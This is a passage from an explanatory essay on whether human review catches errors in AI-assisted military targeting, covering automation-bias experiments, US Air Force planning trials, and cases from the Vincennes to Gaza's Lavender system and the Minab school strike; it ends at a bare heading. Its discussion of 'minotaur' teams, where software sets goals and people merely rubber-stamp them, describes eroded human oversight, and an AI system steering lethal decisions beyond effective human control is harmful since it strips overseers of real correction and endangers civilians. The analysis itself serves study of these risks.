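So far, the person has directed the machine. The defence analyst Paul Scharre called such teams "centaurs", after the mythical creature with a human head and torso on a horse's body. One of his examples is C-RAM, an American gun that uses radar to shoot down incoming rockets and mortar shells. It could fire without help, but military doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces.

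In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect that in many future teams the machine will choose the goals and people will carry them out, rather than the reverse. They call such a team a minotaur, after the monster with a bull's head on a man's body.

Sparrow and Henschke start from the observation that AI has improved faster at cognitive tasks than robots have at physical ones. Software can rank targets, but an army still needs people to load shells, clear buildings and cross mud. Amazon's warehouses already divide work this way, using algorithms to show workers which item to fetch and where to find it. Sparrow and Henschke acknowledge that the argument is weaker in the air, because drones don't have to deal with terrain.

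Speed also favours letting machines decide, because an army that waits for a person to choose targets may lose to one whose software chooses them in seconds. Sparrow and Henschke also expect automation bias to make soldiers treat a machine's advice as orders. A soldier whose headset marks a doorway as a threat will rarely question the warning, and if the system uses drone and satellite data she can't see, ignoring it may endanger her whole squad. They suspect that C-RAM is already a minotaur, because the person who authorises its shots is unlikely to overrule it.

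Finally, they think armies will have moral reasons to accept the arrangement, since faster coordination should prevent friendly-fire deaths and keep more soldiers alive. They find it hard to explain why a machine sending people to die is worse than a human general doing the same, though the idea is disturbing.

Manson's reporting from 2023 and 2024 suggests that Maven had already moved some way towards the minotaur. She told Hendrix that people were involved at six points in the decision process she studied. With Maven, computers replaced people at three of those points, and people became supervisors at another. A commander still made the final decision to strike. Sparrow and Henschke admit that their contrast between centaurs and minotaurs is overdrawn, and that the same team can look like either depending on where one draws its boundary. An analyst who spends her shift confirming labels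 may be part of a minotaur, even though the general who sets the campaign's aims is directing a centaur.

Their reasons for expecting minotaurs are about winning battles and protecting an army's own soldiers, and would hold even if minotaurs killed no fewer civilians. An army could therefore have good military reasons to weaken the second check even where it works, especially if that check nearly doubles the number of launchers that escape.

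## What do experiments show about people who decide with AI advice?

Asking an officer to approve each strike protects civilians only if she rejects enough of the software's mistakes. Several research teams have tried to measure how often people do this, usually by giving volunteers a military-style task and advice that is sometimes wrong. The results seem to conflict. In one study, when a robot disagreed with people's decisions about whom to kill, they reversed most of those decisions, even though the robot disagreed at random. In another, trainee officers almost entirely ignored the labels on their screens.

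### How automation bias arises

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) explain in *What is Human in Judgment?* that automation bias leads to two types of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a grain lorry because the software calls it a launcher. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, for example by overlooking a real launcher that the software hasn't marked with a yellow box.

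One cause is divided attention. An analyst with forty video feeds can't watch them all, so she looks at what the software flags. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) treats handing over mental work in this way as part of what makes the software useful. This reliance becomes a bias when the analyst checks the software's output less than its reliability justifies.

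Past success adds to the problem, because checking the 200th case carefully feels like wasted effort when the software got the first 199 right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better software can therefore make people less likely to catch each remaining mistake, although the total number of missed mistakes may still fall. For example, if the software errs in 10 percent of cases and an analyst catches half of those errors, she misses errors in 5 percent of all cases. If better software errs in 2 percent of cases and she catches only one error in ten, she misses errors in 1.8 percent.

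Agreeing with the machine can also be more comfortable than overruling it. An officer who rejects a recommendation to strike a truck may have to explain herself if the truck later fires rockets at a city. If she accepts a wrong recommendation, she can put some of the blame on the software and whoever bought it. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues call this "moral buffering" in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a paper for the Australian Army. They think it may draw people towards the machine's answer even when they have doubts.

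The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. The crew of the *Vincennes* had correct altitude data in front of them when they shot down the Iranian airliner. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help, because he was convinced it would endanger him. Aversion gets less attention than automation bias, but it can also lead to civilian deaths. For example, an officer who has stopped trusting the software may ignore a correct warning that a building is a clinic.

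### When should a person change her mind?

Changing one's answer after hearing advice isn't in itself a bias. Suppose there are only two possible answers, "enemy" and "civilian", and the person and the machine make independent errors. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the person is right with probability *h* and the machine with probability *m*, the probability that the machine is right in a disagreement is

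*m*(1 − *h*) / [*m*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *m*)]

This is more than one half whenever *m* is greater than *h*. For example, a person who is right 72 percent of the time should usually follow a machine that is right 80 percent of the time, because it will be right in 61 percent of their disagreements. She should ignore a machine that is right only half the time, since it will be right in 28 percent of them.

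The formula treats both mistakes as equally bad. Most people would think it worse to kill a civilian than to let a fighter go, so a careful officer should need stronger evidence to change her answer to "enemy" than to change it to "civilian". She also needs to know roughly how accurate she and the machine are, and the experiments differ greatly in how much they let people learn about this.

### The robot that disagreed at random

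In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) told participants that they controlled an armed drone. According to UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a summary from the researchers' university, participants first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. The researchers urged them to treat the task as real.

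In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said from memory which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed. Participants could keep or change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

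The robot gave random advice. It told participants that it could make mistakes, but nobody told them that the advice was random, and they never learned whether any answer was right.

Two experiments involved 135 people in a laboratory and 423 people online. When the robot disagreed with their identification, participants changed it 58 percent of the time in the laboratory and 67 percent online. When it agreed, they almost always kept their answer. Their first answers were right 72 percent of the time in the laboratory and 65 percent online. After a disagreement, accuracy fell to 54 percent in the laboratory and 41 percent online.

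The university's summary reports that accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50, but that drop applies only to the half of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Over all rounds, final accuracy would have been roughly 63 percent in the laboratory and 53 percent online, which is still a large loss, especially from advice that contained no information.

Participants did not follow the robot blindly. In the laboratory, those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 66 percent, compared with 49 percent for those who changed theirs. Participants were also less likely to abandon an answer of "ally" than one of "enemy". The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than the same robot on a screen, and online, even a plain box that gave its verdict as text changed people's minds in 65 percent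 of disagreements.

That last result suggests that social pressure played only a small part. People who thought the robot was intelligent gave in more often, and on a five-point scale, online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 and their own at 2.9. Changing their answers would have been sensible if the robot had been better, but they were wrong to assume that it was good without evidence.

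Nobody could reliably tell in one session, from how often it disagreed, whether a robot was advising at random or was right 80 percent of the time. The random robot disagreed in six of the 12 rounds, and the more accurate one would have disagreed with a typical laboratory participant in about four or five. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have realised something was wrong with a robot that disagreed half the time, but this expects too much of them.

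The researchers say they did not intend the task to model how armed forces identify targets. The participants were civilians, and the task mainly tested memory, whereas an analyst can usually look at the picture again. The experiment is good evidence that unsure people defer to a machine whose record they can't check, but the two-thirds figure shouldn't be applied to officers in a real headquarters.

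### Trainee officers who ignored the labels

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues got almost the opposite result in 2024. They tested trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, 54 in a first round and 27 others in a second. Each trainee played a gunner protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a person appeared, then approached or walked past one of the soldiers and pulled out either a weapon or something harmless. The trainee could click the mouse to shoot or let the clip run out.

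Each clip in one set showed either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera, and each clip in the other showed either a gun or a phone. The researchers added text labels like those that recognition software produces. A third of the clips had a correct label, a third had a wrong one and a third had none. The first round showed no effect, possibly because the clips were so clear that nobody needed a label, so the researchers darkened and blurred the footage.

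Trainees made the right decision 77.6 percent of the time in clear footage and 69.4 percent in blurred footage. The labels had no statistically significant effect in either kind of footage. In clear footage, trainees were right in 78.6 percent of cases with a correct label, 78.2 percent with no label and 75.9 percent with a wrong one. In blurred footage, they did slightly better with wrong labels than with correct ones, almost certainly by chance.

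This result is weak evidence that labels don't matter. The trainees had plenty of time, and many said they felt no urgency. Half of the labels were wrong, which the trainees could often see, and many said they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake. People are right to ignore labels that are correct only half the time, so the experiment can't show what they would do with software that was usually right. The researchers suggest using software with 80 percent reliability in future trials.

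The sample was also small. The first round produced at most 648 decisions, or 216 for each type of label. Even if every decision were independent, the margin of error for the difference between two types of label would be about eight percentage points in the first round and about twelve in the second. The study could easily have missed a real effect of five points, which would mean many deaths in a long campaign.

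The result on the shooting itself is more worrying, and the paper's interpretation of it appears to be wrong. The text reports that trainees were right 96.1 percent of the time in clear footage when they should have held fire, but only 68.9 percent when they should have shot, and concludes that they hesitated to shoot. The paper's own statistical model suggests the opposite, as these estimates show. They are for clips with wrong labels, in which the person wore military clothing (for the rifle and camera) or was a woman (for the gun and phone).

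| Object in the person's hand | Right decision | Correct in clear footage | Correct in blurred footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | Shoot | 94% | 87% |
| Camera | Hold fire | 32% | 20% |
| Gun | Shoot | 92% | 96% |
| Phone | Hold fire | 86% | 74% |

According to its caption, the chart behind the text's figures groups the results by what the trainee decided, which explains the conflict. So 96.1 percent is the share of decisions to hold fire that were right. It is high because trainees rarely held fire when somebody had a weapon, and it does not measure how often they held fire when they should have.

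Together with the overall accuracy, these figures imply that trainees shot in about 68 percent of the clear clips, although only about half showed a weapon. They must have shot roughly four in ten of the people holding a camera or phone in the clear clips, and about half of them in the blurred ones. These trainees were too ready to fire rather than too hesitant, at least when someone raised an odd-looking camera towards a soldier.

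This makes the failure of the labels more serious. A second opinion about the camera could have saved a life, and trainees do not seem to have used it. They also remained very confident in their decisions, even when they were wrong, which makes it harder for a correct label to help them.

### Nine thousand adults and a class of cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

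In most rounds, participants then received a suggestion that was right or wrong at random. They were told that it came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and that this adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing". They could then change their answers.

The main result is that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. They had a 25 percent chance of doing so, compared with about 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough about a technology to be impressed by it but not enough to know its limits. People also changed their answers more often in harder rounds and when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Those who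 had done well during practice changed their answers less often.

The experiment mainly measured how often people changed their answers, not how often the machine's advice misled them. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin. By the formula above, someone who is nearly guessing should follow almost any adviser that is better than chance. Some of the changes that look like automation bias may therefore have been reasonable.

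In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had been to university. They measured how often people were misled in the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores and several other differences.

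The cadets also paid more attention than the matched civilians to evidence of reliability. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still being tested. The description made almost no difference among the civilians. Cadets were more enthusiastic than the civilians about the benefits of AI but less likely to believe that it is more accurate than people.

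The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, and concludes that the cadets' training had not reduced algorithm aversion. That figure is doubtful because the paper describes selecting only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, yet the analysis seems to cover nearly all the easy rounds with AI advice. Each person had five easy rounds, and AI gave the advice in four of the nine conditions, so the 702 civilians should have had about 1,560 such rounds. The analysis includes 1,592. It counts advice as followed only when the participant switched, so somebody who identified the aircraft correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept her answer would apparently count as having rejected good advice.

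The comparison for wrong advice is more reliable, because the cadets were misled less often than the civilians even though they probably had more chances to be. A person can switch to a wrong answer only if her first one was right, and the cadets' first answers were probably right more often, since they scored 77 percent in practice and the civilians scored 52 percent.

Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove military training was the reason. Other differences between the groups could also have mattered. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were better at identifying aircraft, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The study is still evidence against the idea that soldiers will inevitably do whatever the software recommends, but it doesn't show how the same cadets would behave as tired officers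 who had just approved 400 correct recommendations in a row.

### Does the team beat its better member?

The result of a single experiment can depend heavily on its task, so it helps to combine many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks included diagnosing patients and spotting fake hotel reviews, and few had anything to do with war.

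The researchers expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average team did better than about 74 percent of people working alone. But the teams did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

The average combines two different results. Teams usually beat both the person and the AI when the person was better at the task, but they usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In classifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the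 AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the earlier analysis with newer studies in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second result rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most studies never measured the AI alone. The researchers checked only small samples of their agents' work, but reproducing the earlier pattern by accident would take many errors.

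In targeting, if analysts are still better than the software at recognising vehicles, as they were in the Pentagon's old figures, a team has a fair chance of outperforming both the analyst alone and the software alone. As the software improves, analysts may become the less accurate of the two, and their corrections may start to do harm. Kahn gives an example from US Navy aircraft carriers, where F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

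However, the average loss doesn't apply directly to approving strikes. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and could usually overturn a correct yes or a correct no. An officer who can only veto the software's targets can't add a civilian to the list, though she may wrongly remove a launcher.

### Do explanations help?

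Engineers often propose that software should explain its advice. If it labels a truck as a launcher, for example, it could also highlight the long tube under the tarpaulin. The analyst could then look at the tube and notice that it's an irrigation pipe.

Evidence that this works is mixed. The 2024 analysis found that neither explanations nor telling people how confident the AI was made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 update, AI helped people more when it came with explanations, but the update did not report a similar gain over the better of the person or the AI working alone. Its studies also used different AI systems and tasks, and the researchers warn that these comparisons can't establish cause.

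An explanation is useful if it gives people something to check, but it can do harm if it only sounds convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The review also found that the most effective designs get people to verify the output independently. Neither of the two large analyses tested explanations under fire, and an officer with 45 seconds for a target may not have time to read one.

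How people and AI divide the work may matter more. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when the people and the AI handled different parts of the task than when both worked on all of it. That fits the idea behind Maven, in which software searches and people judge, but only if the people really do judge.

### The US Air Force's planning trials

Most of these participants were students or members of the public. The US Air Force has run a series of trials with serving personnel, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies and a military team built AI tools in about two weeks, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, tried them.

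The news site Breaking Defense reports that in the first trial of 2025, people with AI tools dealt with twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions, and that the machines made errors at a similar rate to people. In the second trial, in July, the task was to choose the best weapon for each target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools took less than ten seconds and were about as accurate as people.

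Major General Robert Claude gave The War Zone a less flattering account. The software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. That makes the software 400 times faster per plan, which is presumably the source of the figure of 400 in Breaking Defense (2025). But some of the software's plans would not have worked. In one of his examples, it did not account for cloud interfering with a weapon that relies on an infrared sensor.

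Speed makes such errors harder to catch. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. According to the Department of War, one algorithm's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, and an adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent. At 70 percent, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones, and at 90 percent they would include 600. No staff could examine them all, so in practice people would check only the few that the software ranked highest.

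In the third trial, in September 2025, American, British and Canadian personnel took about 19 minutes to produce plans, of which 48 percent were viable. The best AI tool took under a minute, and 97 percent of its plans were viable, as Henley reports for the Air Force in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. This compares people with a machine, not with a human-machine team.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, added several qualifications in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting navy ship. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents, and the people forgot parts of them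 while the best software did not. The 97 percent figure applied to only one of the six companies' tools, and its developers had first converted all the documents and spreadsheets into a format it could use.

So trained staff would probably plan a familiar operation better than the result suggests. But wars also produce unfamiliar problems and more text than staff can read, and software that retains every page has a real advantage there. Ohlund also said that generating plans is only one of 13 steps towards an order that forces can carry out.

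These public accounts don't show how often operators approved a bad plan because the machine had proposed it. The Air Force did report that trust rose as people used the tools. One lieutenant said that she started as a sceptic and came to see the output as "about 80% solutions", a good basis to build on. Her trust sounds well judged, but rising trust is good only if the tools are reliable enough to justify it, and it is also how automation bias begins. The series has continued, and in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley again stresses how much teaming can speed up attacks.

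### Why the results differ

The robot study and the Australian one probably got different results mainly because only the Australian trainees could see the machine's mistakes. In both studies, the advice was right half the time. The Australian trainees could compare a label with the object on the screen, and many gave up on the labels after one obvious error. Participants in the robot study could compare the robot's opinion only with a fading memory, and nobody told them who had been right.

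Difficulty also matters because people look for help when they are unsure. When the Australian footage was blurred, more trainees said the labels had affected them, for better or worse, although the effect on their decisions was too small to detect. Time pressure probably increases reliance on advice too, but these experiments don't isolate its effect. Horowitz and Kahn shortened the time and hid more of the aircraft in the same rounds, and the Australian trainees had all the time they needed.

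Skill at the task can help people notice bad advice, as in the bird experiment, and knowledge of AI can help them judge how often to expect it. The West Point cadets had more of both than the civilians. But *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors. The Australian trainees, who were also future officers, were confident as they shot people who were carrying cameras.

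A real targeting cell combines conditions that these studies tested separately. Its officers are trained and can often look at the picture again, which should help them catch errors. But they may also have under a minute for each target, software that is usually right, and little chance of learning later whom a strike killed. These last three conditions encourage officers to defer to the software, so in a busy campaign they will probably accept more wrong targets than the cadets' 8 percent. Any estimate of how many more would be a guess, because none of these experiments measured how often serving officers approve a wrong target after weeks of good advice.

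## Has human review prevented wrongful strikes in real operations?

No armed force seems to publish how often its officers reject a wrong target, so the evidence from real operations comes mostly from disasters. Official inquiries reconstructed the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and of two allied jets in 2003 almost minute by minute. Outside accounts of the strikes in Gaza and on the school in Minab rely largely on anonymous officers and officials who talked to reporters. In each case people were supposed to be able to stop the attack, but what they could know and how much time they had varied greatly.

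### The *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. Seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The cruiser's combat system, Aegis, had tracked the flight correctly. The airliner was climbing steadily, and its transponder was sending a civilian code. But one operator reported a code used by Iranian F-14 fighters, probably because he had left his equipment aimed at the airport and picked up a different aircraft on the ground. A petty officer looked for the flight in an airline timetable but missed it. The flight had left 27 minutes late. As the aircraft came closer, several crew members reported that it was descending and speeding up, but the ship's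 recordings showed it climbing through roughly 12,000 feet.

Captain Will Rogers, who was also running a gun battle, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire, according to the US Navy's investigation under Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The investigators suspected "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an event fit new information to it. After someone called the aircraft an F-14, later reports seemed to confirm the identification.

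The investigators also concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. That finding counts against treating the person as the safeguard. The design was still poor in one respect, because the large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude. Operators had to read it off a small separate display and compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or diving. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, recalls that investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. That is fair, but an arrow on the main screen showing that the airliner was climbing might have saved it.

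David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate *Sides*, followed the same aircraft and correctly decided that it was no threat. He had more attention to spare than Rogers, but his opinion did not change what happened on the cruiser.

### Patriot batteries, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly jets. On 23 March 2003, a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. Ten days later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

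The Patriot software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew thought it was heading for them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's identification equipment was not responding, probably because of a fault. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew could not compare their screen with the wider air picture.

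A British board of inquiry found that the criteria for this class of missile were too broad because they covered weapons from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq might use. It also found that the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had held fire a little longer, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the software would have reclassified it.

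The crew of the *Vincennes* disbelieved correct information from their computer, while the Patriot crew accepted their computer's error. General advice to trust machines more, or to trust them less, would have prevented one of these errors and encouraged the other. The Patriot crew needed an independent way to identify the aircraft but had none.

After the Tornado was lost, the army quickly had crews keep their launchers on standby so that firing would take an extra deliberate step, but this did not save White. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how a headquarters saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile and ordered a battery to make its launchers ready. The battery was in auto-fire mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, apparently without anyone intending it to.

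In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, attributed these deaths partly to the volume of friendly air traffic. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With up to 60 batteries operating, radars had potentially millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate would eventually kill somebody. The same problem arises when a system flags fighters in a city of civilians. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training to make this possible.

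Training seems to have been the hardest of these to change. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for decades, was still arguing in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that crews need far more practice than armies usually give them to catch an automated system's rare errors. An operator who has only rehearsed routine drills can perform them correctly every time and still be unable to catch such errors.

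### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Air-defence crews have only minutes to decide because something is flying towards them. The Israeli officers who reviewed targets in Gaza mostly had no such deadline for each target, yet by some accounts they spent less time on each one than Rogers spent on his decision.

Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli armed forces, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that during the fighting of 2021 its new system produced 100 a day, half of which were attacked. An Israeli military website described the aim as a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. Such a match would be reassuring if the person had worked independently, but if she had started from the recommendation, it might only show that she agreed with everything.

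In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It learned from data on known members, then looked for people with similar features, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phones. In the first weeks of the war it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

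The army approved Lavender for wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred people it had flagged and found that about 90 percent were linked to Hamas. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people flagged would have been flagged wrongly. The true number could have been higher, because the officers said the army moved the threshold when it wanted more targets, and because the training data reportedly included some employees of the Hamas-run interior security ministry whom one source did not consider fighters. Lavender also sometimes flagged police officers, relatives of militants, and people who had been given a militant's old phone.

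Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour shifts. The officers mainly checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check presumably prevented some wrongful strikes, since a woman's name meant that Lavender had made a mistake. It would not have caught the mistake if Lavender had flagged a male teacher who had a militant's old phone. To clear him, a reviewer would have had to look at the raw intelligence, which several officers said the army did not require.

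Approval also came too early to catch some errors. Another program, which the army called "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when a marked man entered his home. Hours could pass between the alert and the strike, and officers described cases where the man had already left and the bomb killed only his family. According to the same investigation, the army permitted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant in the early weeks, and more than 100 for some senior commanders.

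The Israeli army denies much of this. It says that it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently and check that attacking it is lawful. The claim that Lavender is only a database is hard to accept. In a public talk in 2023, the officer who led the data-science centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, said his staff had used machine learning to find Hamas squad commanders by starting from known members and searching for similar people. He added that people made the decisions.

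The 20-second figure is less certain because it comes from a small number of officers, who may have worked in the most rushed units or weeks. The army's written rules may well require more than these officers did. But nothing in the published accounts suggests that a typical review in those weeks was thorough, and the army has not released data on review times or rejections.

Later reporting supports parts of the original account. The New York Times found in December 2024 that an order on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged changing its rules but said it had followed the law. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May of that year, when the Gaza health authorities' toll was about 53,000.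 By these figures, named fighters were about 17 percent of the dead. The army disputed the figures, and the true share of fighters is probably higher because some were not on the list. The totals also don't show which deaths followed a recommendation from Lavender and which resulted from shelling, the rules on civilian casualties, or targets that people had found themselves.

The Gaza evidence strongly suggests that an army can keep a person in the loop while giving them almost nothing to do, but it doesn't provide an error rate for human review.

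### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the war with Iran, American missiles struck a compound in Minab, in southern Iran. The compound included the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school.

The compound belonged to the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school had once been part of the Guard's naval base, but by 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Some pupils were children of Guard officers and others came from local families. Air Force Times, citing a Reuters investigation, reports that the school had a website and was active on social media.

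The Associated Press report *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the morning of the attack. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. At about 9:40, school staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and began calling parents to pick up their children. One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two younger relatives, who said their own father was coming. He heard the explosions ten minutes after leaving for the supermarket. The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound.

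President Trump said on 7 March that Iran was responsible for the strike on the school. A day later the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, according to ProPublica. Iran and Israel do not have Tomahawks (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

### What the targeting staff could have known

At least one American analyst knew about the school. In 2019 the analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years without updating the database.

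That database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office had already criticised the system in 2020. Old entries were not unusual, and in the mid-2010s some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs both databases, labelled the school as a target and passed the label on to Central Command, according to Gizmodo's summary of New York Times reporting. Each later reviewer who relied on the record was working from the same mistake.

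The first day's targets came from months or years of planning, so lack of time was not the basic problem. Staff had far longer than a Patriot crew's minute to discover a school that had a website. Reed (2026), in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, reports that three sources told CNN that senior officers received messages saying the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The officers hurriedly added the targets to the strike list anyway, shortly before the war began. The New Arab adds that the warnings were alerts inside the platform on which staff develop targets.

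CNN's sources say the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the opening of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike. Cohen repeats this account in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* and attributes the word to two of the sources. If they are right, the software gave a correct warning and people overrode it, which makes the case more like the *Vincennes* than Lavender. But the alert apparently concerned the age of the intelligence and did not identify the building as a school. A commander who had seen many old entries cause no harm might have treated this alert as routine.

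Target vetting was another chance to catch the error. In this step, which is optional under American doctrine, staff check that the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is unclear whether anyone did this for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the paper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career, and that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people for the work.

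### The cuts to civilian protection

In late 2022 Congress directed the Pentagon to create the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to reduce civilian harm. Pete Hegseth cut its staff sharply after he became defence secretary. Wes Bryant, who led the center's assessments of civilian harm, said the cuts stopped its work on updating the military's no-strike lists. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of these cuts and Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

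The connection is plausible, but saying the cuts caused the strike would be too simple, because the problems predated them. Bryant says people at the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date when he worked there, and the analyst's note had gone unread since 2019, three years before Congress acted. The cuts stopped an effort to fix these problems, though nobody can know whether the office would have reached Minab in time. Still, a school's presence on a no-strike list gives planners a reason to stop even if nobody rereads the target file, and that kind of independent check was missing.

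### Was the software to blame?

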